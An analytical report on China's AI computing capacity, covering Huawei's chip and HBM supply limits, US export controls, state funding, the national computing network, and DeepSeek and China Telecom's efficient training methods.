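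Chip designers other than Huawei may face a real shortage of SMIC capacity. Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance, competes for wafers and memory with Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and others, and Huawei gets priority over all of them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% by 2028 as rivals take more. A designer could avoid the HBM shortage by using slower memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR, but would still need SMIC's wafers.

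Scarcity is already raising the price of Chinese AI chips. By September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had all raised the prices of their current and next AI chips by 20% to 50%, according to Reuters, as the cost of memory made it harder to expand production.

China's chipmaking capacity is set to grow. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues believe it owns and runs several new factories. If CXMT solves its problems by 2028, Huawei will be able to put more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, and the supply of wafers could then become the limit after all.

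### Many weaker chips in one system

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, so that they can work on one model almost like a single machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, joins 72 chips in one rack. In total processing performance, a CloudMatrix equals about 300 H100s and an NVL72 with Nvidia's B300 chips equals about 280, so Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to reach a similar level.

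A CloudMatrix also needs more HBM, its scarcest component. It contains 3,072 stacks, more than five times the 576 in 72 B300s, though Nvidia's stacks are newer and hold more. Linking more chips makes up for their lack of speed, but China is short of memory and can't build very many systems this way.

The network is expensive too. Copper cables work well inside a rack but not over longer distances, so Huawei connects its racks with optical links, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Each 910C can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others in the group, less than half the 900 that a Blackwell chip can send in an NVL72. Epoch AI points out that bigger groups need more switches, ports and optical modules, which take up space, use electricity and fail more often. If each chip and its connections broke down once every three years on average, an NVL72 would have a fault about every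 two weeks and a CloudMatrix about every three days.

Huawei plans a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which will connect 8,192 chips and is due at the end of 2026. At the same failure rate, it would have a fault about every three hours. At this size Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other one. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data travelling between distant chips has to share crowded links. How well this works depends on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

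Current mixture-of-experts models suit such a system well. They consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store and run. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so slower links reduce performance less. But Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast data can cross the whole system, and there are few results from real use.

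The extra electricity use is probably the easiest drawback for China to accept, since it has plenty of power. Huawei has fewer good options for making each chip faster. It wants to double performance with each of its next two generations, up to 2028, mostly by using larger dies or putting more of them in a package. From 2030 it plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Stacking two large AI dies is much harder, since both have to work and the heat has to escape.

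### The controls on this supply chain

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. A year later, it extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, which the United States added to the list in December 2020.

Washington restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to all of China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make many of the essential machines, introduced their own controls in 2023. But the two governments have often followed US updates about six months late or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese factories have used the delays to order years' worth of equipment. Several foreign suppliers were getting well over 40% of their revenue from China, which gives their governments an economic reason to move slowly. SMIC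 and CXMT also still import chemicals and materials that only one supplier makes, according to SemiAnalysis.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight others, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule also extended US controls to more goods made abroad. Companies had until the end of the month to comply, and Samsung's 7 million stacks reached China before that deadline. Without this delay, Huawei could not have made nearly as many chips in 2025.

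A separate rule issued at the same time added many Chinese firms to the Entity List but left out CXMT, which had stockpiled tools because it expected to be listed. CXMT was still off the list in September 2025. It can also get around some of the controls on tools. To make the vertical connections in a stack, a memory company has to etch deep holes through the silicon. Epoch AI notes that the American company Lam Research can't freely sell China the machines for this, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can. Machines that fill the holes with metal are subject to export controls, but those that bond wafers together are not. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in early 2025 and 45% in the last three months of that year.

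In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required chip factories and packagers outside China to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for a data centre, and to get a licence unless they can show otherwise. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that a designer on an approved list can attest that the chip falls below the performance limit. If the factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, it can instead verify that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. An approved packaging company can do a similar check.

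In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, as part of its rule on remote access, reduced the ways in which designers not on an approved list can show that an advanced chip is harmless. Morrison Foerster says that the effect depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Singaporean start-up that wants Samsung to make such a chip now has fewer options, because Singapore is one of the countries for which AI chips need a licence.

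*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026), a South Korean news report, says the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies in third countries. It warns that Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packagers could lose orders, because approved packagers offered foreign designers a fast route. Chinese designers shut out of foreign factories will probably turn to SMIC, adding to the competition for its advanced lines.

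### State money

China has supported chipmaking with large state funds since 2014. The third national fund, usually called Big Fund III, started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. It put $2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up, has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues say this money is paying for chip factories dedicated to Huawei.

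This money is most useful for things commercial investors would avoid. New factories lose value quickly, and depreciation made up 42% of SMIC's costs in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastland. Production lines with a 25% yield are also hard to justify commercially. A government that cares about security can pay for both, and can support several competing companies at each stage, as China has done in packaging.

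But money is now a much smaller part of the problem. CXMT earned $17.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, nearly nine times what the fund had invested in it. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the same quarter. Eastland notes that SMIC spent less than half as much on new plant and equipment that quarter as a year before, and suggests that SMIC's investment may have peaked. Further subsidies would do little for Huawei in 2027, because the supply of HBM that year will depend on CXMT's yield and on tools that China can't freely buy.

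### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Critics of US policy often argue that the controls backfire by making China build its own industry faster. There is good evidence that the controls have increased investment and demand. Huawei's spending on equipment rose sharply after the United States cut it off from TSMC. James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that sanctions have given SMIC a captive market for AI chips, and SMIC's management felt confident enough to tell customers to expect "fairer pricing". Alibaba's chief executive became more willing to invest in Chinese chips after the November rule on renting chips abroad, according to Eastland, and warned that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

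Chinese state media make a slightly different claim. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) quotes industry observers who think the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, the controls can't be the main reason for the shift, and lifting them would not stop it. China's chip funds and its 2017 AI plan also suggest this, because they are older than the controls on AI chips.

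The boom in Chinese chip companies is also weaker evidence than it looks. CXMT's very high revenue comes partly from a worldwide memory shortage, which has also raised its foreign competitors' profits. SMIC's growth comes largely from chips that the AI export controls don't cover.

The evidence that the controls hold output down is more direct. SMIC is limited to DUV machines, and CXMT has to discard most of the HBM3E it makes. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They want stricter controls, and their estimate for SMIC may be too high, but even a much lower one would leave a large gap. The gap also depends on Huawei finding buyers for 5 million chips, which is doubtful if Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best ones freely.

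Much of the disagreement over whether the export controls backfire comes from treating them as a single policy. The restrictions on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, but the restrictions on equipment and memory keep it from making enough chips to supply them all. If Washington had restricted only Nvidia's sales, the argument that the controls backfire would be very strong, because Huawei would have had guaranteed demand and the means to meet it. With both sets of restrictions in place, Huawei has more orders than it can fill and is raising its prices.

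Selling China more American chips would do little to reverse this while Beijing reserves customers for Huawei. Huawei's sales therefore depend less on the restrictions on Nvidia than they did in 2023, and more on the restrictions on memory and equipment.

The critics could still be right in the long run. Chinese AI developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, and companies would have less reason to use it if they could buy the best foreign tools.

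CXMT's yield will probably be the best early sign of which effect is stronger. If it rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would give Huawei nearly three times as much usable HBM. The controls on etching and deposition tools directly affect that yield, so for the next two years they are likely to affect China's output of AI chips more than the ban on EUV machines does.

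## The national computing network

China can't quickly make or buy many more advanced chips, so the government also wants to make better use of the ones it has. Since 2022 it has encouraged companies to build data centres where electricity is cheap, and it now wants to link them so that a job from Shanghai can run on idle chips in Guizhou. By mid-2026 officials had a live inventory covering roughly 70% of the country's AI computing capacity, but they were still far from being able to send work freely between different companies' data centres.

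### From "East Data, West Computing" to the six networks

Most of China's demand for computing comes from the eastern provinces, where data centres are expensive to build. In early 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" to move some of the work west. It approved eight hubs and planned ten data-centre clusters, according to China Telecom's *东数西算加快云网与数据融合* (2022). Four hubs are close to large markets: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

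China Telecom planned to use its sites in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou for backups and offline analysis, and to keep video and online shopping near the big cities. The national programme began months before the October 2022 chip controls, so it can't have started as a response to them, but the controls have made it more useful to Beijing.

Officials now describe the layout as "8+10+3", where the 3 refers to added zones in which they plan computing and electricity supply together. Wang and Wu report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (2026) that the eight hubs had more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026. The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this figure doesn't cover the west alone.

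On 28 April 2026 the Politburo listed computing power as one of six infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics (SMM's *CPC Central Committee Meeting Focuses on Economic Work, Infrastructure, and AI+ Initiative*, 2026). The official account of the meeting in China Information News (2026) repeats the principle of planning development and security together, but as guidance for the whole economy.

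Beijing also wants the six networks to increase investment while growth is under pressure. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) notes that the pipe network would create construction work during a property slump. In August the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, began setting up a mechanism to coordinate two electricity grid companies, three state telecom carriers and computing companies. That month the NDRC was still working out how to finance the six networks, according to Caixin Global (2026).

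### How a job is meant to reach idle chips

Officials often compare the network to an electricity grid, but People's Daily (2026) points out that it doesn't carry computing power. It carries data and computing tasks to wherever the chips are. The official plan for the network's nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, sets out a process along these lines:

1. A data centre's owner registers its capacity with a regional node, receives a unique identifier for it and files it with the national node.
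2. The node connects to the owner's systems through a standard interface, so that it can see what is available.
3. A user tells the node's service centre what the job needs.
4. The service centre searches for suitable chips and a network route to them.
5. A certified reseller sends the job to the chosen data centre and makes sure that it runs.
6. The node reports the transaction to the national node.

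A product manager at China Mobile told Wang and Wu that where a job runs should depend on its urgency, budget and chip requirements. For example, an animation studio in the Greater Bay Area sends its rendering to a cluster in Guizhou, according to People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026).

By September 2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes. According to Xinhua, a national service platform listed more than 2,000 computing products from over 200 providers and had more than 10,000 business users. Xinhua gives no figure for how much work the platform moves, which would be a better measure of success.

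A separate platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen monitors capacity across the country. In June it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS equal one EFLOPS), or about 72% of the national total. By late August it covered 1.45 million, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). Its share of the latest national total had fallen to about 66%, because capacity was growing faster than officials were connecting it.

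Yicai also reports that the 1.45 million PFLOPS are measured at 16-bit precision. According to other official reports, over 60% of national computing power is monitored, so the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS is almost certainly a 16-bit figure too.

Officials can monitor a data centre without having the right to use it. Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, describes three stages in building the network in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first, an inventory, is about 70% complete. In the second, selected participants should begin to share work over the next five years, initially within one company or between partners. The third, moving jobs among many providers without users noticing, could take "one or two decades".

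The government's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, is much more ambitious, aiming to connect most public computing capacity through common standards by 2028. Common standards are easier to achieve than the seamless service Gao has in mind, so the two timetables don't strictly conflict, but Gao's matters more to a company looking for spare chips.

### Why inference travels better than training

Network delays between every province and the eight hubs are now below 20 milliseconds, according to Science and Technology Daily's *全国一体化算力网加快建设* (2026). This is short enough for a chatbot. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer, and a delay of 20 milliseconds in each direction adds 0.4% to that time. Each request is also independent of the others, so a company can spread its users over many sites.

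Batch jobs, such as rendering a film or labelling a million photographs, are even less sensitive to delay. The main difficulty is moving their data. Sending 10 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours. Cheaper lines therefore matter a lot, and China Securities Journal (2026) reports that the yearly rent for a line has fallen from over a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000.

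Wang and Wu quote a standards official who says that training large models also "can wait in line". This is true if the whole run goes to one distant site. A developer in Shanghai loses very little by training in Inner Mongolia if Inner Mongolia has enough good chips in one place.

Spreading a large training run across spare chips in several cities is much harder. In the earlier example, 10,000 H200s trained a 70-billion-weight model. If those chips were divided equally between two cities, the sites would have to combine their corrections to every weight after each batch of text. At two bytes per weight, each site would send 140 gigabytes. The chips would need about 1.7 seconds to process a batch of 16 million tokens, but a 400-gigabit line would need 2.8 seconds to carry the corrections. If the chips had to wait each time, the run would take about seven weeks instead of 18 days.

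Developers can compress the corrections, exchange them less often or rent more lines. Some Chinese engineers are optimistic about this. *数算融合网络技术发展研究* (刘, 汪 and colleagues, 2025) recommends large-scale cooperation between sites to make up for the lack of computing power at any one of them. Fang Lei, whose company sells computing capacity, told China Securities Journal that model developers could buy from several suppliers and use the sites together. He has a commercial interest in saying so. The more sites a run uses, the more often a fault at one of them will hold up the others.

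### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Only one of them said that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres.

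According to Reuters' (2026) summary of the report, local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The plan was still in early discussions, and the agencies and companies involved did not respond to Reuters. It is unclear whether the 80% refers to the number of chips, their cost or the cost of everything in the building.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calls the sum "peanuts" and objects that it wasn't new. In January 2025, when officials launched guidelines on national data infrastructure, they projected total investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years.

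Trivium is right that the number was old, but the plan may still have been new. The guidelines (*国家数据基础设施建设指引*) are largely about sharing and trading data, so the same sum may cover different things. Trivium also doesn't mention an earlier source for the 80% target, and that target would matter more to Nvidia and Huawei than the total.

Seven weeks after Bloomberg's report, an NDRC spokesperson gave a figure twice as large. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports an expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) adds that the estimate came from unnamed "relevant institutions". Most of the money is expected to come from companies, so the figure is a forecast, not a state budget.

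| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan over five years for data infrastructure | Officials in January 2025, according to Trivium China |
| 2 trillion yuan over five years for data centres | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg's report |
| At least 80% local technology | Bloomberg's report, according to Reuters |
| State carriers run most of the centres | One unnamed person, in Bloomberg's report |
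| 4 trillion yuan for computing networks, 2026 to 2030 | An NDRC spokesperson, citing unnamed institutions |
| Market forces play the decisive role | An NDRC spokesperson |

Spread evenly, 2 trillion yuan is about $59 billion a year. Trivium expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $760 billion in 2026, about 13 times as much. The NDRC's figure comes to $118 billion a year, less than a sixth of the American total. The comparison is rough, because the American companies also spend on things other than AI and build data centres in other countries. The Chinese figures may or may not include Chinese companies' own projects. Tencent alone would spend $49 billion in a year if it continued at its rate from the third quarter of 2026.

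To build most of the network, the carriers would have to spend far more than they do now. China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in computing networks in the first half of 2026, up 71% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua. At that rate, it would invest about 31 billion yuan a year, or 8% of the 400 billion a year in Bloomberg's report.

Trivium concludes that China will need to spend a lot more, but China would have trouble finding enough domestic chips to buy. At an assumed $20,000 each, the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 would cost $30 billion, about half of one year's share of the smaller plan. Extra money could pay for buildings, power lines and foreign chips, but as long as memory supply limits Huawei's output, much of the money spent on domestic chips would only raise their price. Tencent already missed its investment target in 2025, when its investment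 grew by only 3%, and its president blamed a shortage of GPUs.

### Vouchers, cheap power and purchasing rules

Many local governments support the programme by giving companies computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers and another 20 million for vouchers to spend on AI models, according to 廉 (2026). At the November rental price, the 50 million yuan would pay for only about 120 B300s running all year. That could help a few hundred small firms try out AI, but it is too little to help a company train a leading model.

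Hohhot also has a 3-billion-yuan fund for computing and related industries. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, has a similar package of computing subsidies, rewards for electricity use and a 2-billion-yuan fund that has already paid out more than half its money (张 and 徐, 2026).

Vouchers encourage small companies to use existing chips, whereas construction funds add data centres that compete for scarce chips. This can work against the national effort to concentrate chips in large sites.

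The central government also influences which chips the data centres buy. Reuters reported in 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. This rule is stricter than the 80% target in Bloomberg's report, so the new plan may allow some foreign chips at privately funded sites. The best-known site with Chinese chips is in Zhengzhou, where 60,000 were running by July 2026.

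The purchasing rule gives Chinese chipmakers reliable customers and protects state data centres from a sudden loss of supply. It also makes the network harder to run, because it leaves Chinese chips in state centres and Nvidia chips in many private ones. A program written for CUDA has to be adapted before it can run on an idle Ascend cluster.

Providers can get around this by selling answers instead of time on a chip. They install a popular model on each type of chip, and customers pay by the token without needing to know which chip produced the answer. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) mentions "token packages" of this kind. These packages suit companies that want to use an existing model, but not researchers who need to change the training code.

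### Overbuilding and idle centres

In its 2021 plan for the hubs, *算力枢纽实施方案*, the government warned officials against rushing to build and creating a mismatch between supply and demand. Local governments rushed to build anyway, often without considering how much power the local grid could supply, according to Schaefer.

By 2024 China had both a shortage of computing power and idle capacity, as 闫 (2024) observed in *长三角枢纽算力电力协同机制研究*. The government wanted data centres in the hubs' first development zones to fill at least 65% of their racks. This is a weak test because the official definition of data-centre utilisation counts the racks in use, so a centre could pass even if its chips were nearly idle.

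Schaefer cites a cloud utilisation rate of 28% for China, against 60% in the United States. The rate reflects the many state firms and agencies that run their own servers, so it seems to measure how far organisations have moved to the cloud. A ministry's private servers could be busy all day and still lower the rate, so it doesn't show that 72% of China's chips are idle.

Moving these organisations to large cloud companies should still save chips. Suppose ten agencies each need 100 chips 30% of the time, at random, and none otherwise. With separate data centres, they need 1,000 chips in total. A shared pool of 600 would meet their combined demand about 99% of the time. Large cloud companies also have better software and engineers for keeping chips in use.

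Weak demand is probably a smaller problem now than in 2024. China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier. In October, builders in Zhongwei, part of the Ningxia hub, prepared to work through the winter to meet a sharp rise in orders, according to CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026). State television has an incentive to choose a successful site, but the rising prices of Chinese and American chips also suggest that demand has grown.

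The six-networks campaign could again give provincial officials a reason to start projects quickly. Sichuan alone has prepared 497 major projects worth 1.89 trillion yuan across the six networks, according to Yicai's *“六张网”建设加快推进，多地明确编制出台实施方案* (2026). Most of that money, however, may go to water and power.

### How much pooling can recover

ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes about 194,000 H100-equivalents to cover busy hours and spare capacity in inference. As a rough guide, better scheduling could recover all of that if batch jobs filled every quiet hour. That is roughly a tenth of the stock inside China, and a little less than smuggling would bring in over half a year at the 2025 rate.

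The real gain from this would be smaller, because the saving in the example of the ten agencies depended on their busy periods coming at random. Most of China's users are awake and asleep at about the same times, so an idle data centre in Gansu at three in the morning is little use to Shanghai. Companies also need to keep some chips free for sudden demand.

ChinaTalk guesses that only 20% of chips are in use at any moment. If that is right, much of the idle capacity would be outside inference, so pooling could recover more. But a scheduler can't use chips that haven't been installed, and others are too old or have too little memory for current models. The remaining idle chips may be scattered in groups too small for serious training.

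The companies with the best chips have the least spare computing power to share. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that Tencent had long been short of computing power. He described matching different jobs to suitable chips as "a very complex optimisation problem" and thought that companies should focus on using their own chips well. Tencent would gain little by lending its good chips to competitors through a national platform.

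The network is likely to help small companies, hospitals and factories more than the laboratories that train leading models. It could still help those laboratories indirectly. If ordinary inference moved to older chips and Chinese ones, companies that do both training and inference could keep more of their Nvidia chips for training.

### Electricity and inefficient chips

China's clearest advantage in AI infrastructure is electricity. Wallace, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who contributed to the same DigiChina collection as Schaefer, notes that China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025. If those panels average 15% of their maximum output, they would generate enough electricity in a year to run about 34 million H200s, which would have far more computing power than all the world's AI chips had at the end of 2025.

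Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan, or 5 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. An H200 and its cooling use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $600 there. A Chinese system that needed three times as much electricity for the same work would cost $1,800 to power. An operator elsewhere paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would spend $1,200 to power the H200, so cheap electricity would offset half of the Chinese system's extra cost. The remaining $600 a year is small compared with the H200's $27,000 price.

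Plentiful electricity also makes it practical to run systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix, but they still need extra chips and memory. If Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is right, extra electricity would barely increase China's computing power in 2027.

The same costs limit "computing-electricity coordination", the official term for matching data centres' work to the supply of power. People's Daily describes a data centre near Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, that takes on more work when wind and solar power are plentiful. This makes sense for cheap servers, but an H200 that lasts four years costs about 77 cents an hour to own and 7 cents an hour to power at Inner Mongolia's prices. Leaving it idle when wind power is short would waste far more money than it saved, so operators will want batteries or the grid to keep scarce chips running.

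China's data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. All the AI chips ChinaTalk counts in China would use only about 22 billion kilowatt-hours a year at the H200's rate of power use, so most of the electricity probably went to ordinary servers and less efficient equipment. An official at the China Electricity Council, an industry body, told Yicai that computing could use 800 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030, or about 6% of national consumption.

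Reaching that level would take new transmission lines and agreements between the companies that run grids and those that run data centres. In *算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻*, an analysis for the credit rating firm Dagong, 李 and 王 complain that the systems for dispatching power and computing jobs are still disconnected. The NDRC admits that it hasn't solved the problems of joint planning and pricing. The Chinese state has experience with such problems and can solve them without foreign help, but a new power line to Inner Mongolia will be useful for AI only if the data centres there have enough chips.

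## Training AI models with fewer chips

Chinese developers have kept their public models fairly close to the best American ones with a small fraction of the chips, mainly by designing models that need less arithmetic and memory. In 2026 a few of them also trained large models on Chinese chips. The chip shortage has affected the models they release less than it has affected how many experiments they can run and people they can serve.

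### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) treat it as an example of innovation under constraint, because DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 export rules. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million.

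That number covers only the successful run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. Buying 2,048 chips at $27,000 each, the price of an H200 in the licensed orders of 2025, would cost about $55 million, ten times the figure for the run.

The run was still very cheap for such a good model, and three savings explain much of it.

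V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Assuming six operations per weight per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed 18 times as many. The chips still have to store all 671 billion weights, though, so this design makes China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more of a problem.

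DeepSeek also compressed the key-value cache, the record of the conversation that a model keeps in memory. V3 stores a short summary of the numbers for each token and reconstructs what it needs from that. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with about 390 for DeepSeek's first model.

The third saving was 8-bit arithmetic. It doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit arithmetic and halves the memory each number takes up, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision and rescaled numbers in small groups so that one very large value wouldn't distort the rest.

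### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek has since cut memory use much further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges neighbouring tokens into a single cache entry and, in some layers, reads only the entries that seem most relevant. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at roughly 2% of what a common older design would need.

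DeepSeek published its next model, V4.1-Flash, in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several layers now share one set of cache entries, stored as 4-bit numbers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 megabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The same conversation would take 7 gigabytes with V3 and 39 gigabytes with the first DeepSeek model.

V4.1-Flash also uses less computation to read prompts. It builds the cache for its upper layers directly from the output of the lower ones, so most of the prompt can skip the upper half of the model. It uses 8 billion weights per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. This design suits AI agents, which read far more text than they write.

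The table gives rough training compute by the same rule of thumb, which leaves out the work of attention.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
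| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding in DeepSeek's own tests, with less than half the compute. DeepSeek attributes part of this to better training data, so the architecture doesn't account for all of the saving.

### Training on Chinese chips

Nvidia hardware was probably central to DeepSeek's work on V4, so the company's success doesn't show that China can train leading models without Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 report describes checking new code against programs written for CUDA and using a memory feature specific to Nvidia's chips. 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) cites several people in the industry who said DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly to run finished models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei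 Ascend chips* (2026) covers DeepSeek's release of the code it uses for this.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to make Huawei's Ascend 950 the main chip for training V5 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). This would be a much harder test of Huawei's chips than anything DeepSeek has used them for so far.

Other groups have started with post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It usually takes less compute than pre-training, the first stage. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the Shenzhen government said in June 2026 that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes similar work on V4-Flash to improve how it turns business problems into mathematical ones. Feng (2026),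 in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers had done well at inference but were still struggling with training.

A few companies have now pre-trained large models on Chinese chips too. In the biggest reported run, the food-delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 in June on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정승필, 2026), a South Korean report based on China's state-run Global Times. The report doesn't include the type of chip or the model's size or test scores. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s on paper. ByteDance has also pre-trained Seed-OSS on Chinese chips.

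*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 K100 accelerators from the Chinese company Sugon, which together have about the same 16-bit speed as 44 H100s. Even for this small model, the developers needed help from Sugon's engineers to get the software working.

### China Telecom's Xing

China Telecom has published the most detail about training on Ascend. It released Xing 4.1 Preview, a model with 285 billion weights, in early December 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a paper it wrote with Huawei and a university, describes a Xing 4 model of the same size that uses 17 billion weights per token. China Telecom trained that model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the American software that most developers use.

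The engineers designed Xing to suit the 910C chip, which is good at multiplying large grids of numbers but weaker at other arithmetic, and has limited memory bandwidth. They gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, because wider layers mean larger multiplications and fewer small steps between them. This raised training throughput by about 10%.

They also changed how they divided the work between chips. A common method splits the layers into stages, like an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do at the start of each batch, and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. With four stages and eight small batches, the idle share is:

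(4 − 1) ÷ (8 + 4 − 1) ≈ 27%

China Telecom removed the stages. Each chip stores a slice of every layer, and a group of chips reassembles each full layer just before using it. This needs very fast links, which Huawei's systems have within each group. Only the less frequent exchanges cross the slower links between groups.

On a test cluster of 1,024 processors, with texts of about 260,000 tokens, this cut the time per training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. Removing some duplicate calculations cut it to 28.9, and doing one part of the learning step earlier cut it to 24.5. Together, the three changes let the same hardware do almost 50% more training in the same time. The cluster then processed about 170,000 tokens a second, but training on shorter texts should be much faster, so that speed can't be used to estimate how long the full run took.

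Larger clusters also lose more time to background programs. Keeping these programs off the processors that coordinate training raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192 chips.

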